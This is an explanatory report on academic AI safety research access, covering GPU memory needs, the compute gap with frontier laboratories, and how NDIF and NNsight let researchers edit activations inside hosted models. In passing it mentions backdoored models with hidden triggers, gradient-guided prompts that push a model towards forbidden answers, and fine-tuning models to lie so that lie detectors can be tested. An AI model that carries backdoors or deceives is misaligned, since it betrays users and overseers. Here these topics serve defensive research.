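# Shared compute and model access for academic AI safety research

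## What do safety researchers need that universities usually lack?

AI safety research studies how AI systems come to fail, deceive or cause harm, and how their developers can prevent it. Much of it now concerns large language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A few companies, known as frontier laboratories, train the most capable of these models; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. University researchers usually have far less computing power and no access to the inner workings of these companies' models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) treats these as two separate obstacles. It describes the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a public service that hosts large models for research and one of several schemes meant to ease one or both obstacles. How much any such scheme can help depends on the research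 project, because different projects have very different requirements.

### From parameters to GPU-hours

A language model is a long chain of multiplications and additions whose outcome depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion of them. Training sets these numbers. A computer feeds the model text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the token that actually follows, and calculates how the error would change if each parameter moved a little. These rates of change are called gradients. The computer then changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the cycle over an enormous quantity of text. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a much smaller set of examples, usually to give it a particular skill or habit.

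Inference means running a trained model. The parameters stay fixed while the model's layers transform the input text one after another to produce the next token. The numbers that the layers compute are called activations. They differ for every input and are the closest thing to a record of what the model is doing. A researcher can read them, or can overwrite some of them during a run to see how the answer changes, which is called an intervention.

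AI models are trained and run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once. Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB of memory and at its peak performs just under 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Each operation is a FLOP, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses the common approximation of six FLOP per parameter per token, so training a model with 405 billion parameters takes about 2.4 trillion FLOP per token.

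Computing centres measure use in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour. Xu and colleagues estimate that training Llama 3.1 405B in sixty days takes 18,478 H100s, or 26.6 million GPU-hours (Meta reports that it used more than 16,000 H100s). *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which the typical academic could use about four GPUs at a time. The model does not fit on four H100s, but if it did, training it on them would take about 760 years.

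### What it takes to hold a model

To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit entirely in GPU memory. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits (two bytes), so the 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the model needs at least eleven of them, not counting working memory.

Eleven is too few in practice. Inference also needs room for activations and for a running store of the text so far (the key-value cache), and the software reserves part of each GPU for itself. Xu and colleagues put the calculation in general form:

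GPUs needed = (parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory) ÷ (usable share × memory of one GPU), rounded up.

If 80 per cent of its memory is usable, each H100 offers 64 GB, and the number needed for the parameters alone rises to thirteen, the figure Xu and colleagues give. A standard server with eight H100s has only 640 GB in total, which is not enough. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta therefore spreads the model over sixteen GPUs in two servers. Training needs even more memory, because the computer must store gradients and several running totals alongside each parameter. That takes roughly sixteen bytes per parameter, compared with two for inference, and Xu and colleagues calculate that holding it all requires 102 H100s.

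Models with a trillion parameters are no longer unusual. The French company Mistral released the parameters of one, Mistral Large 4, in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). At 16 bits each, a trillion parameters take up 2,000 GB, which exactly fills twenty-five H100s. With the same 80 per cent allowance, they need thirty-two, or four full servers. At 4 bits each, they take up 500 GB and need seven H100s, or eight with the allowance. Those eight make up one server, with about 12 GB left over for working memory.

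Laboratories with small budgets therefore usually compress models this way (quantization). NVIDIA describes a 4-bit method that fits Llama 3.1 405B onto two of its H200 GPUs, which have 141 GB each. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a study of hidden computation in language models, used 4-bit copies of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 because the full versions exceeded the available memory. Quantization is a more serious compromise for studying a model's internals than for everyday use. Rounding the parameters slightly changes the activations, so the researcher examines a slightly different model from the one released.

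Some model designs save arithmetic without saving much memory. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for any one token, according to its Hugging Face model card, *Kimi K3*. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which consists largely of separate blocks, called experts, and uses a few of them for each token. The next token may need different experts, so all of them have to be kept in memory. Even at the 4 bits in which Moonshot publishes it, K3 needs at least 1,400 GB, or eighteen H100s. *Trillion-Parameter MoE in a Box* (2026) reports that, with eight users at once, parameters rather than working memory take up 87 per cent of the memory in use for K3 and 96 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

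### What a researcher may see

Even with enough computing power, researchers cannot run a model whose owner will not release it. Anyone may download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, subject to its licence. A proprietary model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, stays on its developer's machines, and customers reach it through a website or a programming interface. *The Fabric*, NDIF's introduction to its service, describes this as black-box access, meaning that users can send inputs and receive outputs but cannot observe or alter the computation in between.

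Internal access is the ability to read or change a model's activations, gradients or parameters. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls the complete form white-box access and distinguishes several more limited forms. In one of these, de facto white-box access, a researcher can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its parameters. Almost every technique the paper lists works as well under this arrangement as with a downloaded copy. A company could therefore, in principle, grant internal access through a controlled interface without handing over the parameters. This would be a form of the structured access that Bucknall and Trager (2023) examine in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*.

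Researchers cannot tell from open weights alone how a model was trained. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents six models with their whole development history, notes that developers rarely release the data or the intermediate states of a model in training. Casper and colleagues call access to such material "outside-the-box" access, and researchers cannot replace it by probing the finished parameters.

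### Four kinds of safety work

What a university lacks depends on which experiment it wants to run.

| Kind of work | Access it needs | Rough scale of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Studying internals | Activations, often gradients and parameters | Enough GPU memory to hold the model: one GPU for a small model, sixteen for Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits |
| Training models with deliberate flaws | Parameters open to fine-tuning, then internal access to the result | One to eight GPUs for models of 14 to 32 billion parameters; over a hundred to retrain all of Llama 3.1 405B |
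| Testing behaviour | Black-box access | No GPUs of one's own for a model behind an interface; a few thousand dollars in fees for a broad set of tests |
| Developing training methods | Parameters, and preferably training data, code and intermediate versions | Eight GPUs for trials on small models; thousands for a full training run at the largest scale |

Testing behaviour is by far the cheapest of these. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that running Kimi K3 through the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a well-known collection of capability tests, cost $2,437. A safety test of similar size would cost about the same, which a university can afford. However, as Casper and colleagues argue, testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so a model may pass every test and still contain a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears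 only after a particular trigger. Access to gradients improves the odds of finding such behaviour because testers can calculate which change to a prompt pushes the model towards a forbidden answer, while black-box testers have to guess. Fine-tuning can also reveal dangerous abilities that a model has but does not ordinarily display.

Researchers deliberately plant flaws in models so that they have a known answer to check against. For example, they fine-tune a model to lie about some topic, then test whether a detection method finds the lie. This work can use small models, so universities are fairly well placed to do it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical handbook on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, gives figures for ordinary training, but training a model to have a flaw takes the same amount of memory. A model with 14 billion parameters takes up about 28 GB at 16 bits. Researchers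 can fine-tune it on a single H100 by compressing the original parameters and training a small set of additional ones, but adjusting all 14 billion takes the handbook's full machine of eight H100s. The handbook also advises adding 20 to 30 per cent to the budget for failed runs.

Interpretability, the study of a model's internals, can require a lot of GPU memory but little computing time. *Beyond Release* (2025) observes that this research often needs the parameters themselves. It then requires all the memory calculated above, even if the experiment takes only a few seconds once the model is loaded. A researcher who reserves sixteen GPUs for an afternoon of this work may leave them idle for most of it.

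Training methods are the hardest for university researchers to study. A new way of teaching a model honesty may work on a small model and fail on a large one, and the only sure way to find out is to train the large one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developing a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and independent researchers often lack the money, machines and infrastructure to study training methods as effectively as company researchers do. They can still test an idea on a small scale, but they need someone else's cluster to find out whether it works on a large model.

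### Why curing one shortage leaves the other

*Context is Key* (2024), a study of forecasting with language models, ran into both obstacles in a single experiment. One of its methods has to load a model's parameters into memory. That ruled out GPT-4o, OpenAI's proprietary model, because there was nothing to load, and a thousand more GPUs would have changed nothing. It also ruled out Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download, because the method needed more than 24 H100s working in parallel to process one example. The subject was not safety, but an interpretability researcher would have hit the same two walls. (Twenty-four is also nearly twice the thirteen that the parameters alone require, so an experiment's own working memory can matter a good deal.)

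Wider evidence suggests that publishing parameters is not enough to get large models studied. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and looked up how well the models in them performed on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which blind guessing earns about 25 per cent. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6 per cent used models that scored below 40 per cent, although much stronger open-weight models had come out by then. They suspect that engineering and infrastructure problems are the cause. Beyond about 70 billion parameters, a researcher must split the model across machines and then make the experimental code work with the pieces, which requires specialist skills. Some researchers may have preferred small models because they are easier to take apart, so the figure does not measure only the shortage of machines.

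A university with enough GPUs can probably use a strong open-weight model to study general questions, such as how language models represent a falsehood. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the four strongest models were all closed, but open ones were only about four months behind. Researchers studying one company's product still need access to that product, because a hidden flaw in Claude or GPT may not exist in an open model such as Kimi K3. The four-month estimate also covers only publicly available models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that leading companies have more capable systems in-house.

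Public bodies and companies offer three kinds of support. Shared hosted models, such as those of NDIF, are already loaded on a public cluster, where many researchers can run experiments on the internals of the same open-weight model. Allocations of computing time, such as those of the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), give a project a fixed amount of machine time or credit to spend on any model it can obtain and run. Companies mostly grant credits and seats for their proprietary models, judging by the OpenAI and Anthropic programmes listed in *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026). These pay for more use of a model but do not give access to its internals.

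## How large is the compute gap between universities and frontier laboratories?

Estimates of the compute gap range from almost nothing to a factor of tens of thousands because researchers have measured different things. In published papers, university and company teams typically report similar numbers of GPUs. However, the largest training run with a public estimate used about 35,000 times the computation that an allocation of 10,000 GPU-hours provides. Much safety research needs an amount of compute between these extremes because it requires a large model but does not have to train one from scratch.

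### What academics can use

Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, called the problem the "compute divide". They compared 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology firms and the world's fifty top-ranked universities had increased their participation in AI conferences since 2012, when deep learning (training many-layered neural networks) took off. Based on the papers' text, they attributed the divergence between large firms and less prominent universities to computing power. In their account, a rich university can be on the same side of the divide as a company.

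For *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024 about the GPUs available to one person or project. About 60 per cent of the respondents were doctoral students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, while better-equipped ones could use four for weeks, or eight to sixteen for days. Only 10 per cent had access to H100s, then the newest data-centre GPU. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* still relied on this survey in November 2026, although its hardware data were by then two and a half years old.

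In the survey, 85 per cent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing, so they could not rent hardware their university did not own. Renting is also more expensive over a long period. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a server with eight A100s, the generation before the H100, at under $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. Forty-one per cent of respondents said their institution's cluster could not link several machines for one job, so they could not have run Llama 3.1 405B on it at 16 bits, which requires two linked servers.

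The percentages are rough because the sample is small and Khandelwal and colleagues recruited it through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels. Averages also hide large differences between respondents. A Swiss respondent expected 10,000 H100s for the country's universities, while a professor at an American liberal arts college had four desktop GPUs in a single computer.

Khandelwal and colleagues then estimated what such hardware could train. They timed a few training steps on each set of GPUs, using different ways of saving memory, and extrapolated to a full run. Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, originally took 64 GPUs three days to train. With better settings, four A100s could train it in 18 days, less than half the original GPU time. The 6.9-billion-parameter version would take the same four GPUs 170 days. An academic with typical equipment can therefore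 train a small language model from scratch, but in practice only up to a few billion parameters.

Shared national machines add to what a university owns, but they do not reach everyone equally. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that between 2014 and 2023, the top tier of American research universities accounted for about 71 per cent of users and three-quarters of computing time on the resources that the US National Science Foundation supports. Official totals can also overstate this help because, as Lavinda points out, a programme may count a credit award as access even if the researcher never manages to activate it.

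### What published papers report

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined the hardware reported in 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference. Teams with at least one industry author reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams did, and about 30 per cent of them had better hardware than the best-equipped academic team.

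Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied later years in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* and found a smaller difference. They collected 34,828 papers accepted at eight conferences between 2022 and 2024 and identified 5,889 about foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as language models. The median paper used four GPUs. GPU use did not differ significantly between academic and company papers. Only work on pre-training, the initial training of a model, used clearly more GPUs.

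The two results are probably compatible. Besiroglu and colleagues compared averages, which a few very large projects can raise sharply. In Hao and colleagues' data, for example, the median is four GPUs but the mean is 46. When they measured hardware speed instead of counting chips, companies dominated the top of the range. The typical company paper therefore looks much like the typical university paper, and the difference comes from a small number of huge projects.

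Papers are also a poor record of the compute researchers used. Only 16.5 per cent of the papers in Hao and colleagues' collection gave a number of GPUs. The team surveyed 229 first authors and, for 140 papers, could compare the published number with the author's own account. In 46 per cent of these cases, the author had used more GPUs than the paper stated, often for unpublished experiments. Conference papers also don't cover the work that frontier laboratories keep private, which probably includes the largest projects.

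Hao and colleagues found that papers by teams with more GPU access had higher acceptance rates and more citations, although they note that a university's reputation and contacts could explain part of this. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of language-processing papers, argues that the advantage is not reliable.

### Who trains the largest models

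The divide is clearest among the models that take the most computing power to train. Besiroglu and colleagues analysed 650 notable models, defined as highly cited, historically important or the best of their time at some task. Among the quarter that used the most computation for their period, the share produced by academic laboratories fell from about 65 per cent in the early 2010s to about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams made up only of company researchers produced 81 per cent of this group. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that in 2024 industry built nearly 90 per cent of notable models of all sizes and academia built none.

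Among models that learn from unlabelled data, as language models do, the largest that Besiroglu and colleagues found from an academic-led team was the protein model ProtT5-XXL. Even with supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, the team trained it with less than 1 per cent of the computation used for industry's largest model at the time of the study.

Some of the difference reflects choice, because academic research covers a wider range of subjects, as Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge, and much of it has no use for a giant model. However, they found signs that academics leave a field as it becomes more expensive. Across 25 areas of machine learning between 2012 and 2021, a 10 per cent rise in compute-related words in abstracts was associated with a 1.7 per cent fall in the share of papers by purely academic teams. For language modelling, the fall was 2.8 per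 cent. Words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" are a crude measure of computing power, and a correlation cannot show that cost drove the academics out.

### What the frontier laboratories have

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, thirteen times its estimate for Llama 3.1 405B.

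Such estimates vary in quality. Epoch AI can calculate a model's training compute when the developer reveals the size of the model and its training data, or the number of GPUs and how long they ran. Otherwise it usually infers the figure from the model's scores on standard tests. When it checked this second method on models whose training compute it already knew, the inferred figures were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. In its list of models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, Epoch AI rates the figure for Llama 3.1 405B as high-precision, that for GPT-4.5 as low-precision and that for Claude Opus 4 as speculative.

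There appears to be no public estimate of training compute for any closed frontier model released in 2026. Epoch's list contains none, and developers often treat the figure as a trade secret, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). Comparisons with Grok 4 therefore use a model from the previous year. Epoch projects about thirty models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the start of 2027, which suggests that runs of this size are no longer exceptional, but the projection extrapolates past trends and does not count actual models.

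The largest training run is also an incomplete measure of a laboratory's advantage. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each new GPT model used roughly a hundred times as much computation as the one before, until GPT-5 broke the pattern in 2025. OpenAI's total computing power roughly quadrupled that year, though its largest run alone might have suggested no growth. Epoch estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Academic researchers also run experiments, so a company's total capacity is arguably the fairer comparison.

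Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of that total for five developers, converting different chips into the equivalent number of H100s.

| Developer | H100 equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
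| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

At these rates, OpenAI would use up 10,000 GPU-hours in about 21 seconds. Reported figures suggest that in 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computing capacity to serve its products and half for research and training. Dividing 1.7 million by an academic's four GPUs gives a ratio of over 400,000, but this compares a whole company with one person, so the ratio is a poor measure of the resources of an individual safety researcher at OpenAI.

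Individual data centers are also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, first in November 2026 at about 1,037 megawatts, compared with the average of about 800 that the city of San Diego draws. Power is only an approximate guide to computing speed because newer chips do more with each watt, and about one in five of Epoch's estimates is off by a factor of more than 1.4. Measured by computing speed, the largest data center was equivalent to about 760,000 H100 chips in May 2026, and this record had doubled every seven months since August 2024. A company can use a site of this size to test many ideas at once. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data center at the time could repeat the training of GPT-4 more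 than twenty times a month.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together invested $413 billion in 2025, and in May Quartz (2026) reported a projection of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026. Those totals cover everything the four companies build, including capacity they rent to customers outside frontier AI. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, which is closer to what a frontier laboratory uses. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that an American computing department at the 90th percentile spends $45.5 million a year on research of all kinds. One training run of Grok 4 cost an estimated $490 million, nearly eleven times as much.

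Chips are still available outside the largest AI companies. Epoch estimates that at the end of 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI accounted for 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Meta owned about another third. Anyone can rent an H100 from a cloud company for about $2 an hour. At that price 10,000 GPU-hours cost about $20,000, which many research grants could cover, but no research grant could cover the Grok 4 run.

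### Two worked comparisons

How far public computing time would go towards a frontier training run depends on how much useful work each GPU does. In a large training run, an H100 falls well short of its peak speed because it spends much of the time waiting for data from memory or other GPUs. A reasonable assumption is 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful FLOP a second, or about 40 per cent of the peak. Xu and colleagues' estimate of 26.6 million GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B implies almost exactly this rate.

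Take first a project with an allocation of 10,000 GPU-hours:

10,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP = 1.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP

Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or about 35,000 times as much.

Now suppose that a government gave one project an entire public machine with 5,400 such GPUs, roughly the size of Britain's Isambard-AI:

5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP ÷ (5,400 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP a second) = 2.3 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds

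That is a little over seven years, assuming that the machine never stops and no other project uses it.

Epoch AI also estimates the Grok 4 run at 246 million H100-hours, which gives a check that does not depend on the assumed speed.

| | Counting FLOP | Counting GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated size of the Grok 4 run | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 246 million |
| Allocations of 10,000 GPU-hours needed | 35,000 | 24,600 |
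| Time on 5,400 GPUs | 7.3 years | 5.2 years |

The two columns differ because Epoch's figures imply about 5.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP a second for each GPU, which is faster than the rate assumed here. Neither column is precise, because Epoch based its estimates largely on public statements by xAI that it describes as often vague. Even allowing for an error of a factor of two, a public machine of this size cannot reproduce a frontier training run in any useful time. If frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year, a machine that needs seven years to reproduce one of today's largest runs would need about thirty-seven to reproduce one of next year's.

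For a researcher studying a finished model, the same 10,000 GPU-hours would keep Llama 3.1 405B loaded on sixteen H100s for 26 days, long enough for a substantial set of interpretability experiments. They would also cover one complete training run of Pythia-6.9B, which by Khandelwal and colleagues' measurements takes eight H100s 32 days, or about 6,100 GPU-hours. A researcher could then plant a flaw in a small model from the start of its training and watch how it develops. The factor of 35,000 applies only to a researcher who wants to test a new training method at the scale of Grok 4.

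### The gap in models studied

Few academics can train large models, so they study the ones that companies release. Google published the language model BERT in 2018, for example, and Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of NeurIPS papers on BERT and its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Meta's open-weight Llama models were the most common choice in Hao and colleagues' collection. One can therefore also measure the gap by how far the models that academics study fall behind the best available.

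The main evidence is a survey of 184 interpretability papers by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues. Most of the recent papers in it used models that scored below 40 per cent on the MMLU exam. The team started with the 411 works cited in one 2024 review of interpretability research. They removed papers from before 2019, papers without experiments, and papers that used only closed, custom-built or non-transformer models (the transformer is the standard design for language models). For each remaining paper, they recorded the largest model studied and looked up its MMLU score on public leaderboards. Some older models had no score, so the team used the score of the model nearest in size.

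In 2019 and 2020, the median open-weight language model that developers released was 2.7 times as large as the median model that researchers studied. By 2024, it was 10.3 times as large. Researchers had moved to bigger models, but more slowly than developers had.

The count covers only papers cited in the review, which may favour influential early work, much of it on small models. Work on some of the 2023 papers must also have begun before strong open-weight models came out. Nobody appears to have repeated the count for 2025 or 2026. Updating the 60.6 per cent figure would not be very useful, because small models have improved so much that a new count would probably find far fewer papers below 40 per cent on MMLU, even if researchers were still using models of the same size. Updating the ratio of model sizes would be more informative.

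Mozilla estimates that the best open-weight models are only about four months behind the closed ones. At fivefold growth a year, four months corresponds to a factor of about 1.7 in training compute. This conversion is rough because better training methods and data also improve models, but 1.7 is much smaller than the tenfold difference in size between the models that developers released in 2024 and those that interpretability researchers studied. On these figures, studying small models puts academic safety researchers further behind the frontier than lacking access to closed models does.

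## How does the National Deep Inference Fabric let many people experiment inside one model?

NDIF keeps large open-weight models loaded on a public computing cluster in Illinois. Researchers write a short program that specifies which activations to read or change, send it to the cluster, and receive only the numbers they asked for. Nobody needs a private copy of the model, so one set of GPUs can serve many research groups. But each group must be able to alter the model's computation without disrupting anyone else's experiment. NDIF's developers first solved this by having users send a graph, which describes the experiment using a limited set of mathematical operations. Users now send Python code instead, which is harder to make safe.

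### Funding and machines

Northeastern University in Boston runs the project, with computer scientist David Bau as lead investigator, according to the university's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* (2024). The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant. According to NSF, the aim was to give American researchers advanced language models on a platform that shows the models' internal computations, which no academic facility then offered.

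HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models* lists the NSF award, number IIS-2408455, as a cooperative agreement that runs from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028. NSF first committed $1.6 million and had raised the total to $6.2 million by August 2025, about two-thirds of the announced $9 million. Agencies often release large awards in instalments, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean a cut. The full award is less than 2 per cent of the estimated cost of training Grok 4.

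The grant covers a computing service, a software library and a training programme. For the training, NDIF works with the Public Interest Technology University Network, a group of 63 universities and colleges, to provide course materials and workshops around the country. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a good deal of AI safety research, also gave grants to several of the researchers who wrote the 2024 paper on NNsight and NDIF.

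The computers belong to the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* describes the original plan, which relied on a new system, DeltaAI. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also name DeltaAI as the service's main computing infrastructure. NDIF now names an older NCSA system, Delta, instead. In June 2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed one server with eight H200 GPUs and six servers with four A40s each, 32 GPUs in all.

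### Turning "truth" into "lie"

Researchers use NDIF through NNsight, a free Python library that works with PyTorch, the most common toolkit for building neural networks. They write an experiment with NNsight, and NDIF runs it. Researchers can also use NNsight without NDIF, with a model on their own computer.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues demonstrate the system with a small experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family. In each layer of this model, attention moves information between tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. The MLP expands a token's activations into a list of 14,336 numbers, called neurons, and then compresses the list with a final multiplication.

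The experiment gives the model the prompt "The truth is the". At the last token, it sets three neurons in layer 16 (numbers 394, 5490 and 8929) to the value 10, just before the final multiplication. The remaining layers run as usual on the altered values, and the model continues with "lie" instead of "truth". The example is meant to show how the software works, and a single prompt is no evidence that these neurons track honesty in general.

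With the variable names slightly simplified, the central part of the program is three lines long:

```
with model.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    mlp.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    result = model.output.save()
```

Here `mlp` refers to the final multiplication in layer 16's MLP, and `-1` means the last token. The second line makes the intervention and the third requests the model's output.

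In the published design, the first line opens a tracing context, in which NNsight records the operations in the indented lines without running them. Programmers call this deferred execution. At this stage, the researcher's computer needs only a skeleton of the model, which contains the names and shapes of its layers but none of the 8 billion parameters. PyTorch can use the skeleton to check that the recorded operations fit together, so researchers can find many mistakes before they send anything.

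In a forum post, *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, a member of the team explains that the developers chose these blocks over other ways of writing experiments because researchers can write complicated changes in ordinary PyTorch code and still read them easily. The same intervention takes three lines with NNsight and six in plain PyTorch. The shorter code is convenient, but more importantly, NNsight has a complete record of the experiment, which it can send to another machine.

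When the block ends, NNsight assembles the record into an intervention graph. With `remote=True`, NNsight converts the graph to JSON, a common text format, and sends it to NDIF. Without it, the same code runs on the researcher's own machine. A student can therefore develop a method on a small model with one GPU, then change the model's name and use NDIF to try it on a large one. The neuron numbers would also have to change, since each model has its own.

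NDIF's front-end server receives the request and passes it to the GPUs that hold the chosen model. Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 16 GB, so it fits on one GPU. For Llama 3.1 405B, NDIF splits each layer's parameters across many GPUs, a method called tensor parallelism. One of these GPUs, shard 0, receives the graph and forwards the whole graph to the others.

Splitting a layer makes interventions harder, because the neurons a researcher wants to change may be on different GPUs. NDIF's technical manual for NNsight describes a solution for models that run on vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models. The GPUs exchange their slices until each has the complete set of activations. Each GPU then runs the researcher's code on that complete set, and the result is split again before the model continues. The researcher writes the code as though the model were on a single machine.

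The model processes the prompt normally until the final multiplication in layer 16. NDIF overwrites the three neurons there and lets the remaining layers run. Shard 0 then collects the results, sends them to storage on the front-end server and notifies the researcher's computer, which downloads them.

Only values marked with `.save()` are sent back to the researcher's computer. The example saves the model's whole output, which is a score for each of about 128,000 possible next tokens at every position in the prompt. The researcher's computer then picks the highest score at the last position. The researcher could also pick the token inside the block and download a single number. Reducing the download matters more in experiments that involve many layers, which can produce far more activations than anyone would want to download.

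According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, NNsight supports all 217 of PyTorch's basic operations on arrays of numbers, so researchers can calculate gradients, change how attention works or train small additional components, as well as overwrite neurons.

### The intervention graph

A graph, in the mathematical sense, is a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues start by describing the model itself as a computation graph:

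C = (V, A, E)

V is the set of values, such as the activations that leave a layer. A is the set of operations, such as multiplying activations by a layer's parameters. E is the set of edges, each of which is an arrow either from a value to an operation that uses it or from an operation to the value it produces. Each operation may take several values but produces only one, and each value may feed several operations. The graph is acyclic, so following the arrows from a node never leads back to it.

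A researcher's edit is a second, smaller graph, C′ = (V′, A′, E′), with its own values and operations. Two sets of arrows connect it to the model:

- Getters, G ⊆ V × A′, carry a value from the model into one of the researcher's operations.
- Setters, S ⊆ V′ × A, carry a value from the researcher's edit into one of the model's operations.

An intervention consists of the edit and both sets of arrows, I = {C′, G, S}. The intervention graph is the union of all the edits in an experiment, and interleaving means joining them to the model.

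A researcher can write the truth experiment as two edits. In the first, a getter takes the 14,336 numbers about to enter the final multiplication in layer 16. The researcher's operation sets three of them to 10, and a setter passes the altered list to the multiplication. The second edit has only a getter, which takes the model's output so that NDIF can save it.

Some combinations of getters and setters are impossible to run. Suppose a researcher wants to read the output of layer 20, double it and use the result as the input to layer 10:

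layer 10 → layers 11 to 19 → layer 20 → double → layer 10

If an edit doubles a value from layer 20 and writes it to layer 10, the combined graph contains a cycle. Layer 10 cannot run until the doubled value is ready, but layer 20 must run first to produce that value, and it depends on layer 10. The opposite edit, which reads layer 10 and writes to layer 20, works because layer 10 runs first.

To exclude such cycles, the paper requires that for every getter (v<sub>i</sub>, a′<sub>j</sub>) and every setter (v′<sub>k</sub>, a<sub>l</sub>), no path along the arrows leads from a<sub>l</sub> to v<sub>i</sub>, or from v′<sub>k</sub> to a′<sub>j</sub>. In the example, a<sub>l</sub> is the first operation of layer 10 and v<sub>i</sub> is the output of layer 20. A path leads from a<sub>l</sub> to v<sub>i</sub> through the layers between them, so the graph is invalid.

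The condition makes sense only if it applies to each edit separately, as the paper's notation suggests. If it applied to a whole experiment, it would forbid even the truth example, which writes to layer 16 and reads the output of a later layer. It is also somewhat stricter than necessary, because a cycle arises only if the value the researcher reads affects the value they write. An edit could write a constant to layer 10 and subtract the same constant from the output of layer 20 without creating a cycle, but the condition would forbid it.

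A researcher who wants to feed layer 20's output into layer 10 can use two runs. The first saves layer 20's output, and the second writes the saved numbers into layer 10. This works because the numbers are already constants when the second run starts, so it doesn't have to wait for layer 20 to compute them.

Because the graph is a text file, researchers can also store it with their results or send it to another laboratory. That laboratory can repeat the experiment without rebuilding the original software set-up, which takes considerable work when a model is spread over many GPUs.

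### Sharing one copy safely

Without safeguards, sharing a model could easily ruin an experiment. If two researchers were using the same copy of Llama 3.1 70B, and one doubled some parameters in layer 16 and forgot to restore them, the other would unknowingly measure a damaged model. A malicious user could do worse, for example by reading other people's prompts or filling the GPUs' memory.

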